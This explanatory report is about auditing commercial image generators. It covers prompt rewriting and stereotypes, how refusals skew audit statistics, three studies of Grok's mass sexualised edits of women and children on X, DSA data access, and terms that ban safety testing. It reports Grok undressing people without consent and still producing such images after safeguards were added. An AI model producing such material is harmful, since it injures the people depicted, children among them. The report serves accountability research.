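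To separate the two explanations, the team used prompts that GPT-Image had revised for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English. They ran the original and revised versions through SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, which don't rewrite prompts. Qwen2.5-VL again described the pictures. The table gives the share of descriptions that contained a particular word, based on about 270 prompts per country:

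| Country | Word | Image model | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | Flux | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | union | SDXL | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| United Kingdom | rain | Flux | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | Flux | 0% | 14.3% |
| Australia | desert | SDXL | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| United States | suburban | Flux | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India | kurta (a long shirt) | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |

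After prompts were rewritten, at least 13 words became significantly more common in descriptions of each model's images, and only one or two became rarer. Urman and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts where a word appears in only one of the two descriptions. If rewriting made no difference, the word should appear about as often in descriptions of images from the original prompts as in those from the rewritten prompts. There are fewer separate stereotypes than words, because "union" and "jack" usually refer to the same flag. A few of the words, such as "sunrise" and "sunset" for the United States, are hardly stereotypes.

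India was a partial exception, because some of the stereotyping came from the image models. They produced images of bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts. Rewriting added other stereotypes, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

Markedness also rose. For the United Kingdom, the median distance from the baseline pictures, whose prompts named no place, increased from 0.588 to 0.698 in Flux and from 0.647 to 0.708 in SDXL. For India in SDXL, it increased from 0.775 to 0.780, which could be chance. This is weaker evidence than the word counts because a rewriter also adds details unrelated to culture, such as "bright, clean lighting", which can also move a picture away from the baseline.

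Flattening scores for the pictures rose by 34% in SDXL and 52% in Flux for the United Kingdom, but by only 1–7% for the United States and India. Some of these scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so they appear to be sums and shouldn't be compared with the scores for the revised prompts.

Some of the cultural details Qwen2.5-VL described might not have been in the pictures. The team compared 150 descriptions with their pictures and found no such case. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, which is far too low to explain the rise in British flags.

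The experiment shows directly that rewriting can cause stereotyped pictures, but only for four countries, in English, with one small chat model (GPT-5.4 nano) rewriting the prompts and two open models drawing the pictures. For DALL-E 3, Imagen and most of the other pairings, the evidence shows only that the revised prompts and the pictures are skewed in the same direction.

Urman and colleagues extended the test to Switzerland, where flattening was among the highest. They made pictures from three kinds of prompt: the German, French or Italian translation, the English prompt with "in Switzerland" added, and GPT-Image's revision of that English prompt. Comparing the second and third isolates the effect of rewriting, for which they report a median distance of 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in Flux. For the change of language and the rewriting together, the median was 0.85–0.89 in SDXL and 0.71–0.75 in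 Flux. Rewriting added words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", whereas the change of language added mostly neutral words such as "billboard".

This supports the main result for one more country, but the team didn't remove cases where an image model had failed to interpret the German, French or Italian prompt. The rewriter also received English text, whereas in the product it would receive text in the user's own language and often answer in that language.

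A more direct test was possible while Imagen 4 was available. Google Cloud lists the exact version in the study among the models whose rewriter customers could turn off. Sending the 8,960 prompts with the rewriter on and then off would have measured the rewriter's effect in a commercial system for every pairing.

### What a refusal hides

When a system refuses a request, the auditor gets no image and often can't tell which stage blocked the request. Even OpenAI's error messages don't always name the stage. In Urman and colleagues' study, refused requests also returned no revised prompt. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether the user's words or something the rewriter added triggered a filter.

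A generator rarely refuses prompts evenly across an audit, so the images it returns can give a distorted view of how it treats the full set.

The number of prompts recorded as blocked also depends on how often the auditor tries again. Urman and colleagues made up to five attempts for each picture. They wanted five pictures per prompt from DALL-E 3, so they recorded a prompt as blocked only after 25 refusals. They wanted one picture per prompt from each of the other two systems, GPT-Image and Imagen, so five refusals were enough. Under these rules, DALL-E 3 produced no picture for 152 of the 8,960 prompts, GPT-Image produced none for 105, and Imagen produced a picture for every prompt.

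These counts of 1.7% and 1.2% understate how often a user's first request would be refused. If a system blocks a prompt half the time, and attempts are independent, all five attempts will fail only about 3% of the time. If it blocks the prompt 90% of the time, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, and 25 attempts only 7% of the time. The DALL-E 3 figure therefore comes from a much stricter test than the GPT-Image figure, and the two systems probably differed more on a single request than the totals suggest.

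OpenAI also tells developers not to resend a blocked request automatically without changing it. But an auditor who changes the prompt is no longer testing the same thing. The simplest rule is to send each planned request once and record any refusal as the result. The auditor can still repeat requests that failed because of a server error or a rate limit.

### Uneven blocking of political prompts

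DALL-E 3's refusals were almost all for political prompts. There were 640 of these, so if all 152 blocked prompts were political, the system blocked nearly a quarter of the category. The rates differed greatly between places:

| Political prompts to DALL-E 3 | Refused |
|---|---|
| China, in Simplified Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan, in Traditional Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 52% |
| Russia, in Russian | 50% |
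| English-speaking places | under 17% |

The percentages probably refer to the 100 pictures the team requested for each pairing, since 72% of the 20 political prompts isn't a whole number. Repeated requests for the same prompt tend to have the same result, so it is safer to treat the 100 pictures as 20 observations. Even then, the gap of at least 55 points between China and the English-speaking places has a margin of error of about 26 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though chance could easily explain the difference between China and Taiwan.

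Urman and colleagues describe the pattern as geopolitically skewed and note that many of the places most affected are not democracies. Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies, so the lack of democracy can't fully explain the pattern. A filter that is stricter about current conflicts would also fit the four highest rates, as would one that works poorly in some languages. The prompts' language changes with the place they are about, so the data can't separate the effects of the two. An auditor could separate them by sending the same political prompts about China in English.

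GPT-Image refused a smaller share of prompts, and its refusals were spread more widely across subjects. It refused most often on policing and crime, immigration, and politics, but no more than 20% of prompts in each.

The missing prompts hardly affect the study's average scores. If 15 of the 280 Chinese prompts were missing, and would have scored 0.2 higher on markedness than the rest, the average would change by only 0.01. The same gap would seriously weaken a claim about how DALL-E 3 depicts Chinese politics, because most of the evidence would be missing.

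### How far refusals can move a result

Suppose an auditor sends 100 requests for a lawyer. The system refuses 20 and returns 80 pictures, of which 60 show men. The auditor reports that 75% of the lawyers are men. If the system had answered all 100 requests, the share could have been different:

lowest possible share = men in the pictures / all requests = 60/100 = 60%

highest possible share = (men in the pictures + refusals) / all requests = (60 + 20)/100 = 80%

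The figure is lowest if all 20 missing pictures would have shown women, and highest if they would all have shown men. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate, here 20 points.

More requests do not narrow this range. With 10,000 requests and the same rates, it would still run from 60% to 80%. The margin of error widens it further, to roughly 50–88% with 100 requests and about 59–81% with 10,000.

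The right figure depends on the claim. An auditor who reports that "75% of the lawyers that users received were men" doesn't have to guess what the refused images would have shown. The auditor needs the range to describe what the system would draw without refusals, or to compare systems. If a second system refuses nothing and draws 70% men, the auditor can't tell which system would draw a larger share of men without refusals, because 70% lies inside the first system's range.

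Knowing at which stage the refusals happened can make some parts of the range more plausible. If most images were blocked after generation, for sexual content, the filter may have discarded pictures of women more often than pictures of men, and the true share would then be closer to 60%. This is still a guess, so the auditor should publish the full range next to it.

### Reporting refusals

An audit should report refusals for each prompt, since an overall rate of 1.7% can hide a rate of 72% for one group. This invented example shows the minimum:

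| Prompt | Requests | Refused | Pictures | Men | Share of men in the pictures | Range if nothing had been refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | 100 | 2 | 98 | 14 | 14% | 14–16% |
| A lawyer | 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60–80% |
| A politician | 100 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40–90% |

The refusals hardly affect the result for nurses, but the politicians could be anything from a majority of women to nearly all men, depending on what the refused requests would have produced. Without the refused column, the politicians would look like the clearest case of bias in the table.

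The auditor should also state the retry rule, apply it equally to every system and list technical failures separately. The report should list each prompt that never produced an image, because these prompts are easy to miss when calculating averages from a folder of images. If the provider gives the stage or reason for a refusal, the auditor can break the refusals down further, with "unknown" as a separate category.

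Some failures won't appear in any of these columns. When a rewriter replaces a politician's name with a generic description, the system still returns a picture, so the request looks like a success. An auditor who can see the revised prompts should count such substitutions separately. An auditor who can't see them has to check each picture against the original prompt.

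## Auditing the images that users have already made: the Grok case

An auditor can study a generator without sending it any prompts, by sampling the pictures its users have already made. Such a sample reflects what people ask for as well as what the system draws. If the sample is random and the auditor knows how many pictures users made in all, estimating a total takes one multiplication:

pictures of a given kind = share in the sample × all pictures made

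Sampling also means that auditors don't have to make harmful test pictures, which can be a crime. But the method only works if outsiders can see the pictures, and most generators show a picture only to the person who asked for it. Grok was an exception on X, xAI's social network, where it has a public account. A user can reply to somebody's photo, tag the account and ask for a change, and Grok posts the edited picture as another public reply. Pictures made on Grok's own website or app are private unless the user shares them.

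In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

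### Three studies of the same weeks

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, was the first to publish. On 2 January, without filtering by content, it collected about 20,000 pictures that Grok had posted since 25 December at the request of 8,500 users. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) describes how a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then labelled each picture by whether it showed a person, their apparent gender and age, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini.

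CCDH, the campaign group behind the 2024 election tests, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The New York Times (Conger et al.) analysed 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January, using one model to detect women and another to classify pictures as sexual or not.

| | AI Forensics | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
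| Period | 25 December–1 January | 29 December–8 January | 1–7 January |
| Pictures analysed | About 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Anyone in revealing clothing (including swimwear), in a sexual position or with certain other sexual details | Sexualised pictures of women |
| Labelling | One vision-language model | AI-assisted | Two models |
| Manual checks | 100 pictures, plus all those that appeared to show someone aged 18 or younger | Review of apparent children, and possibly more | A selection |
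| Share | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

The manual checks are the hardest part to judge. Bouchaud writes that looking at 100 pictures confirmed Gemini's percentages, but a share near 50% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the check could have caught little beyond a gross failure of the labelling. The Times did not say how many pictures its reporters reviewed or how often the models were wrong.

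Accounts differ on how CCDH classified the images. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the classification as AI-assisted, but a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. If people reviewed only the images that the software had flagged, they could remove false positives but not find the images it had missed.

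### Why the shares differ

Chance explains almost none of the gap. With 20,000 independent pictures, the margin of error would be about ±0.7 points. Bouchaud's pictures aren't fully independent, because the average user in the sample requested more than two of them, but even 8,500 independent pictures would give a margin of only ±1.1 points.

The definitions explain much more of the difference. The Times counted only women, and Bouchaud reports that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Applying that share to the AI Forensics result gives 53% × 0.81, or about 43% of all pictures, which is close to the Times's 41%. If the same split held in CCDH's sample, about 53% of its pictures would be sexualised images of women, still ten points above the adjusted AI Forensics figure.

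Part of the remainder probably comes from CCDH's broader definition, which also covered sexual positions. Timing may matter too, because the AI Forensics period ended the day after Musk's post, while CCDH's ran through the following week, when far more people were using the feature. The different labelling models could also account for several points. Applying all three sets of labels to the same thousand pictures would show how much, but none of the groups has published such a comparison.

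The way each group found its pictures is another possible cause. CCDH reports a random sample. AI Forensics says only that its collection was unfiltered and incomplete, and it declines to generalise beyond those pictures. The Times did not explain how it picked its 525,000. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ±0.1 percentage points, but a large sample can still be skewed by how it was selected. For example, a collection tool that finds popular posts first would overrepresent pictures that attracted attention.

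"Sexualised" is also too strong a word for some of the pictures. Under CCDH's definition, an ordinary beach photo counts because of the swimwear. AI Forensics' term, "minimal attire", describes what a labeller can see and leaves the reader to interpret it. But the term misses other abuse. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the example of using AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which would not count as sexual in any of the three studies.

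### From 101 pictures to 23,000

The most widely repeated number from these studies is CCDH's estimate that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised pictures of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's figures, which are enough to rework the estimate. CCDH found 101 such pictures in its sample of 20,000, and its totals imply that Grok posted about 4.62 million pictures in the period:

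101 / 20,000 × 4,620,000 ≈ 23,300

Each picture in the sample therefore stands for 231 pictures on X. A different random sample would have contained a few more or a few fewer than 101. For a rare result, the standard error of the count is roughly its square root, here about 10:

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121 pictures in the sample

Multiplying both ends by 231 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate of 3 million sexualised pictures is far more precise (about ±1%) because it is based on 12,995 pictures from the sample.

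Writers often cite CCDH's estimate without its range. In December 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) put the number of images of child sexual abuse material at "at least" 23,000, but that is the middle of the range, and a careful lower bound would be 19,000. CCDH also counted images of children in swimwear, which may not meet a country's legal definition of abuse material.

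Labelling errors add uncertainty beyond the sampling range. According to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*, manual review confirmed the cases in which people appeared to be under 18. This should have removed most obvious false positives, but reviewers can still mistake a young-looking adult for a teenager. If one in five of the 101 images showed adults, the estimate would fall to about 19,000. If the labelling had missed one in five of the images that belonged in the category, the estimate would rise to about 29,000.

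The formula for correcting labelling errors requires a miss rate, which takes a lot of work to measure for something this rare. If the labelling missed 25 such pictures among the other 19,899, an auditor who rechecked a random 1,000 of those 19,899 would expect to find about one.

Bouchaud's figures for children are easy to misuse. Gemini classified 2% of the AI Forensics pictures as showing someone aged 18 or younger, which would scale up to more than 90,000 of the 4.62 million, but most of those pictures were not sexual. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the whole sample. CCDH's rate was 0.5%, a gap too large for chance, though CCDH's wider definition and later period may explain some of it. Bouchaud searched only the pictures where Gemini had estimated a low age, so the 30 exclude any child whom Gemini classified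 as an adult.

### What public pictures leave out

None of the three studies could measure consent. A picture of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether she asked for it, a stranger did, or she doesn't exist. The surrounding posts offer some evidence. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok, the user was not the author of the original post. This makes widespread abuse very plausible, but it isn't a rate of abuse, because the figure covers every kind of request, including factual questions, and the author of a post isn't always the person in its photo. An auditor could get closer to a rate by reading a few hundred of the conversations and recording who posted the photo, who asked for the change and whether the person pictured objected.

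Information about the users is also limited. AI Forensics later stated that 83% of users requesting images appeared to be male. In Bouchaud's original account, that figure comes from the 30% of profile photos that contained a face. First names gave almost the same figure, but only 27% of usernames included one.

A sample of finished pictures also contains no refusals, so it can't show how often Grok complied with requests. Even if Grok had declined nine out of ten requests to undress someone, the same pictures could have appeared, provided enough people asked. AI Forensics could have estimated the compliance rate by matching requests to Grok's replies. It had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and a language model classified at least a quarter of them (about 12,500) as requests for a picture.

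Pictures also disappear. South West Londoner reported that 29% of the 101 sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. A group that started collecting that day would have found about 29 of them and estimated a total of fewer than 7,000.

The largest gap in samples of public replies on X is material made in the separate Grok app and website. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) that its analysts had found criminal imagery of children on a dark-web forum whose users credited Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. No sample of public replies on X would have included that imagery. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This confirms that people used Grok to make material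 much more explicit than what appeared on X, but the group doesn't present the conversations as a random sample, so we can't tell from them how common it was.

For the same reason, these studies can't be used to rank Grok against other generators. Nobody has a comparable sample of private ChatGPT images, and the two products may attract different requests. Ranking the systems would require sending the same prompts to each.

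Sampling is good at revealing things nobody thought to test. While measuring clothing, age and public figures, Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda. The requests were visible on X, and some were so direct that a basic input filter should have stopped them.

### What xAI changed

On 8 or 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. About a week later it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to the app or website.

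AI Forensics repeated its measurement and found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. It took this as a sign of new safeguards, which is likely but not certain, because the users had also changed. Verified accounts made 22% of the pictures before the payment rule and nearly all of them afterwards, and paying users may always have made different requests. AI Forensics could have separated the two effects by comparing verified users' pictures before and after the rule.

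Sending prompts can settle a question like this more directly. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised pictures of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented. This shows that the safeguards could fail, even though the AI Forensics figure shows that such pictures became much rarer on X.

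xAI has also gone after users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first case of this kind, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The company was itself facing lawsuits that blamed it for what Grok produced.

### What regulators have done

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok ten days later. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January.

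Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a final decision by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

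British law has nearly the same gap as the three studies. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic or the user can share it with other users of the service. The rule that covers pornographic pictures requires age checks.

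The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of its service. Vergnolle writes that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An outside count is most useful here, because 101 pictures in a random sample of 20,000 are hard to reconcile with that rating. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the week Vergnolle's article appeared.

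### Asking a platform for its data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law with extra duties for online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies must assess the "systemic risks" of these services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and Article 40 gives researchers access to data for studying them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two routes:

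- Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask for data that is publicly accessible on the service. They don't need official vetting and can work for a non-profit.
- Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's countermeasures work. This can include data that isn't public.

For Grok on X, the first route could supply a random sample of public requests and pictures. The second could in principle provide data that the three studies lacked, such as refused requests and deleted posts.

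AlgorithmWatch, which ran the 2024 audit of politicians' pictures, had tried the first route in June 2025, six months before the Grok scandal. It asked X for data to help detect accounts that promote "nudify" apps. According to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*, X rejected the application for failing to show a link to the systemic risks in the law. Another research group, the DSA Data Access Collaboratory, found that X had rejected many other requests in the same words. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and got no answer.

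Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, so this is one side's account. X's reason is hard to accept unless the application was much vaguer than Marsh suggests, because the systemic risks the law covers include illegal content and gender-based violence. AlgorithmWatch made similar requests to other companies. Apple and Google gave it access to app-store data fairly easily, while Meta attached burdensome conditions, some of which made it harder to report content that broke the rules.

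At the end of 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing them (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced it will join the case (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). AlgorithmWatch could now test the plan by resubmitting its request.

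Researchers who collect public posts without X's permission take a legal risk. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok figures.

### Generators outside the large platforms

The DSA covers X because X is a very large platform. In January 2026, AI Forensics wrote that the DSA did not cover Grok's own website and apps. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", so X should have included it in its risk assessments. The Commission's decision could settle how far that argument applies.

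ChatGPT is a second test. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The additional duties apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

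The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may count as a related system but say this remains open. The same doubt applies to image generation, since making a picture usually involves no web search. Even if the law covers ChatGPT's pictures, the right to public data would be of little use to an auditor, because most of the pictures are private. Access for vetted researchers looks more useful. AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether Google's AI search summaries take readers away from news sites.

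These rules would not cover a generator with neither a search function nor a public feed, however many people used it, or a model that people run on their own machines. Auditors of those systems have to send prompts themselves or make do with the pictures that users choose to post elsewhere.

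## Usage policies, account bans and protection for testers

An auditor has to accept the provider's terms before sending prompts to a commercial generator. These terms are a contract, and can forbid an audit that is legal and technically easy. A provider can close the account of anyone it catches breaking them, or sue.

### What the terms forbid

The table compares the main rules of four providers in early December 2026. The rules come from Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its faults, and adversarial prompting means writing prompts to get around a system's safeguards.

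| | Midjourney | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated requests | Bans "automated tools" | Allowed through the API | Not covered in this policy | Bans "unauthorized automated or non-human means" |
| Testing the safeguards | Bans "adult content or gore" and attempts to infringe copyright | Bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Bans "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters" | Bans "adversarial prompting" and attempts to make illegal content |
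| Using the pictures | Not for competing products | Not for training competing models | Not for deceiving people | Not for training competing models |
| Exceptions | None in the terms | Case by case, for approved partners | Possible on scientific and other grounds | For an "official Red Team" or with written consent |

Midjourney's ban on automation rules out most large audits. AlgorithmWatch's 2024 study of politicians, which sent its requests through a relay, would break the current terms. An auditor could ask for an exemption, since the company's community guidelines, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, mention "a few rare exceptions that are explicitly granted". Midjourney makes its users' pictures public by default, and an auditor could in principle sample them, as researchers did with Grok's, but would have to do it by hand because the ban also covers tools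 that only access the service.

Grok's public replies fall under X's terms. According to ConductAtlas, under the version dated 15 January 2026, anyone who views more than a million posts in 24 hours owes $15,000 per million. Collecting all 4.62 million pictures from CCDH's study period in one day would cost about $69,000, if each was in a separate post. Spreading the work over five days would avoid the charge, but not the other legal risks of collecting posts without X's permission.

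OpenAI's rules are harder to interpret because they allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" but ban "unsolicited safety testing", and define neither. Generating a thousand portraits of lawyers and counting the men is evaluation on any ordinary reading. Sending violent prompts to see whether a filter blocks them is safety testing, so the auditor would need an invitation from OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch's audit falls between the two, because its prompts were harmless but one aim was to check whether OpenAI kept a safety promise. On a strict reading, OpenAI can veto any outside test of its safeguards, even though these are the tests that most need to be independent.

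OpenAI also forbids classifying individuals by inferring their "sensitive attributes". Generated faces don't belong to real people, so an auditor can probably ask an OpenAI model to label the apparent race of lawyers in generated images. Measuring the model's error rate on photographs of real people is more likely to break the rule.

Publishing the results can also cause trouble, because OpenAI's ban on training competing models extends to outputs that someone made for an evaluation and later used for training. An auditor who posts 10,000 pictures so that others can check the labels can't control how they are used. A notice stating the restriction would be a sensible precaution, although OpenAI doesn't promise it would be enough.

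Since 20 November, companies that give customers direct access to OpenAI's models have also needed OpenAI's approval. An auditor who uses a reseller should ask whether it has that approval, because without it the auditor could lose access partway through data collection.

Google is the only one of the four that lists scientific work as a reason for an exception. When it added that wording in December 2024, it said the exceptions cover some academic and journalistic uses (*We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*). But Google says only that it "may" make exceptions, and the policy doesn't explain how to request one. The possible penalty is also unusually broad. According to Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can restrict a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email.

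Someone who runs a downloaded model has no account to lose but is still subject to a licence. Under xAI's licence for Grok 2, a downloadable text model, anyone who downloads or uses the files accepts the terms (xAI, 2025). *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's licence for Llama 2, another text model, ends a user's access if they use the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit. Such a term could deter an artist from testing whether a model copies protected work and using the results in court. For other tests, these licences are hard to enforce because the developer can't see what someone generates on their own computer.

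### Two testers banned by Midjourney

Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films for Marvel and Warner Bros. In December 2023 he found that an early release of Midjourney version 6 could produce near-copies of film images, including a famous still from *Joker*, and he posted them on X. According to the AI researcher Gary Marcus, Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day. Southen said the company also removed him from its Discord group. Midjourney had not responded to the criticism when The Decoder published *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023).

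Southen opened a second account, published more results, and lost that account as well. He then began working with Marcus and opened two more accounts to finish the work, but Midjourney banned both. Marcus and Southen write in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that Midjourney refunded none of the subscriptions. In two weeks they found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games. Only some of the prompts named the film, and the single word "screencap" was enough to produce pictures that closely resembled film frames.

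Just before Christmas, Midjourney added a clause to its terms that threatened legal action or a permanent ban for trying to violate intellectual property rights. Marcus and Southen believe the company was trying to suppress their findings and warn that the clause could discourage similar tests. The clause is still in force. The terms no longer include a second addition, in which Midjourney promised to "come find" people whose deliberate infringement cost it money. The 2026 terms instead require users to cover Midjourney's costs if their use of the service leads to a third-party claim.

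Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher, was making pictures for a book when the prompt "dystopian resort" produced nudity he hadn't asked for. He contacted The Debrief, a news site, which tested Midjourney with his help on 31 January 2024 and easily got nude images from the prompt "beach party". Less than 24 hours later, Boucher found a message saying that Midjourney had banned him. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that the message gave no reason and that the company didn't answer the site's questions. Boucher asked for a refund, his earlier pictures and the data Midjourney held on him, but had received nothing when the article appeared.

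He had gone to the press partly because he saw no good way to report the problem privately. He told the Daily Dot that Midjourney's only email address was for billing, and that the company sent people with other questions to a Discord server with about 17 million users.

Because Midjourney gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it was punishing criticism or enforcing its content rules. An automatic ban is quite plausible in Boucher's case, since the tests had just produced nude pictures, which the service forbids. Testers can be flagged without publishing anything. AP's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* reports that when journalists asked for a picture of Donald Trump and Joe Biden shaking hands on a beach, they got a warning on the first attempt and an "abuse alert" on the second. Southen's first ban looks more like a person's decision,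 because it came on the day he posted his results and extended to the Discord group. The later bans are weaker evidence of retaliation, since many services remove people who return after a ban.

### What the automation rules are for

A month after Boucher's ban, Midjourney banned every employee of its competitor Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion. Midjourney had linked paid accounts to a Stability employee, whom it suspected of using a bot to collect prompts and the resulting images, which could serve as training data. The activity disrupted Midjourney's service for 24 hours on 2 March 2024, according to Cartoon Brew's *AI-rony*.

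This time, Midjourney gave a reason within days. On a call with users on 6 March, it blamed "botnet-like activity from paid accounts", according to a Verge report quoted by Slashdot. Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said the company had not ordered any scraping and suggested that any disruption was unintentional. David Holz, who runs Midjourney, replied that he had sent Mostaque information to help him investigate. The public has seen only Midjourney's side of the evidence, and Midjourney banned a whole company's staff over one person's suspected conduct. Still, a provider needs some way to stop a program that can take its service offline.

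That doesn't justify banning all automation. If Midjourney supplied a third of AlgorithmWatch's pictures, the audit sent it about 2,900 requests over a month, or roughly 100 a day. Midjourney's terms treat this the same as an attempt to copy the whole collection. A daily limit, or a rule that allowed slow, declared programs, would separate the two.

### How strong is the evidence that testers are deterred?

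The bans on Southen and Boucher are well documented, although most of the details come from the two men. Little is public about other cases. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and say Midjourney has suspended researchers most often. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check what the researchers did or why they lost access. Southen is also one of their paper's 23 authors, so its account of his bans is not independent. The Debrief reports that Midjourney had earlier banned people who made compromising pictures of politicians to warn about misinformation, but doesn't name them.

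Southen and Boucher both obtained pictures that the provider's rules prohibit or that might infringe copyright. Their cases are weak evidence about the risk for someone who only counts men and women in pictures of nurses, unless that person automates the requests.

Drawing on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, Longpre and colleagues make the wider claim that fear of losing an account or being sued stops people from testing at all. They report that a researcher may choose to test text rather than images because images are more provocative. They also describe people who share their findings only within a small circle because they don't know what they can safely publish.

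Longpre and colleagues admit that this is an "imperfect sample". It leaves out people who gave up on safety research, so it could understate the problem. But Longpre and colleagues were also campaigning for a change in policy, and they don't report how many projects were abandoned. Most testing concentrates on models from Meta and OpenAI, which would fit with researchers avoiding stricter companies. But they also give simpler reasons. People can download Meta's models, while OpenAI's are popular and available through an API, and OpenAI often enforces its rules loosely.

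In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They conclude that the terms would prohibit research on breaking through a model's safeguards, however important it is. They also found Google's rules scattered across several documents, which makes it hard to know which ones apply. The comparison is good evidence of what the contracts forbid, but not of what researchers do, and the team lists interviews with affected researchers as future work.

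The closest figure on deterrence comes from social media research. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from Elon Musk. The fear had a basis, since he had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that year. No provider is known to have sued an independent auditor of an image generator, and the deterrent effect on those auditors may be much smaller.

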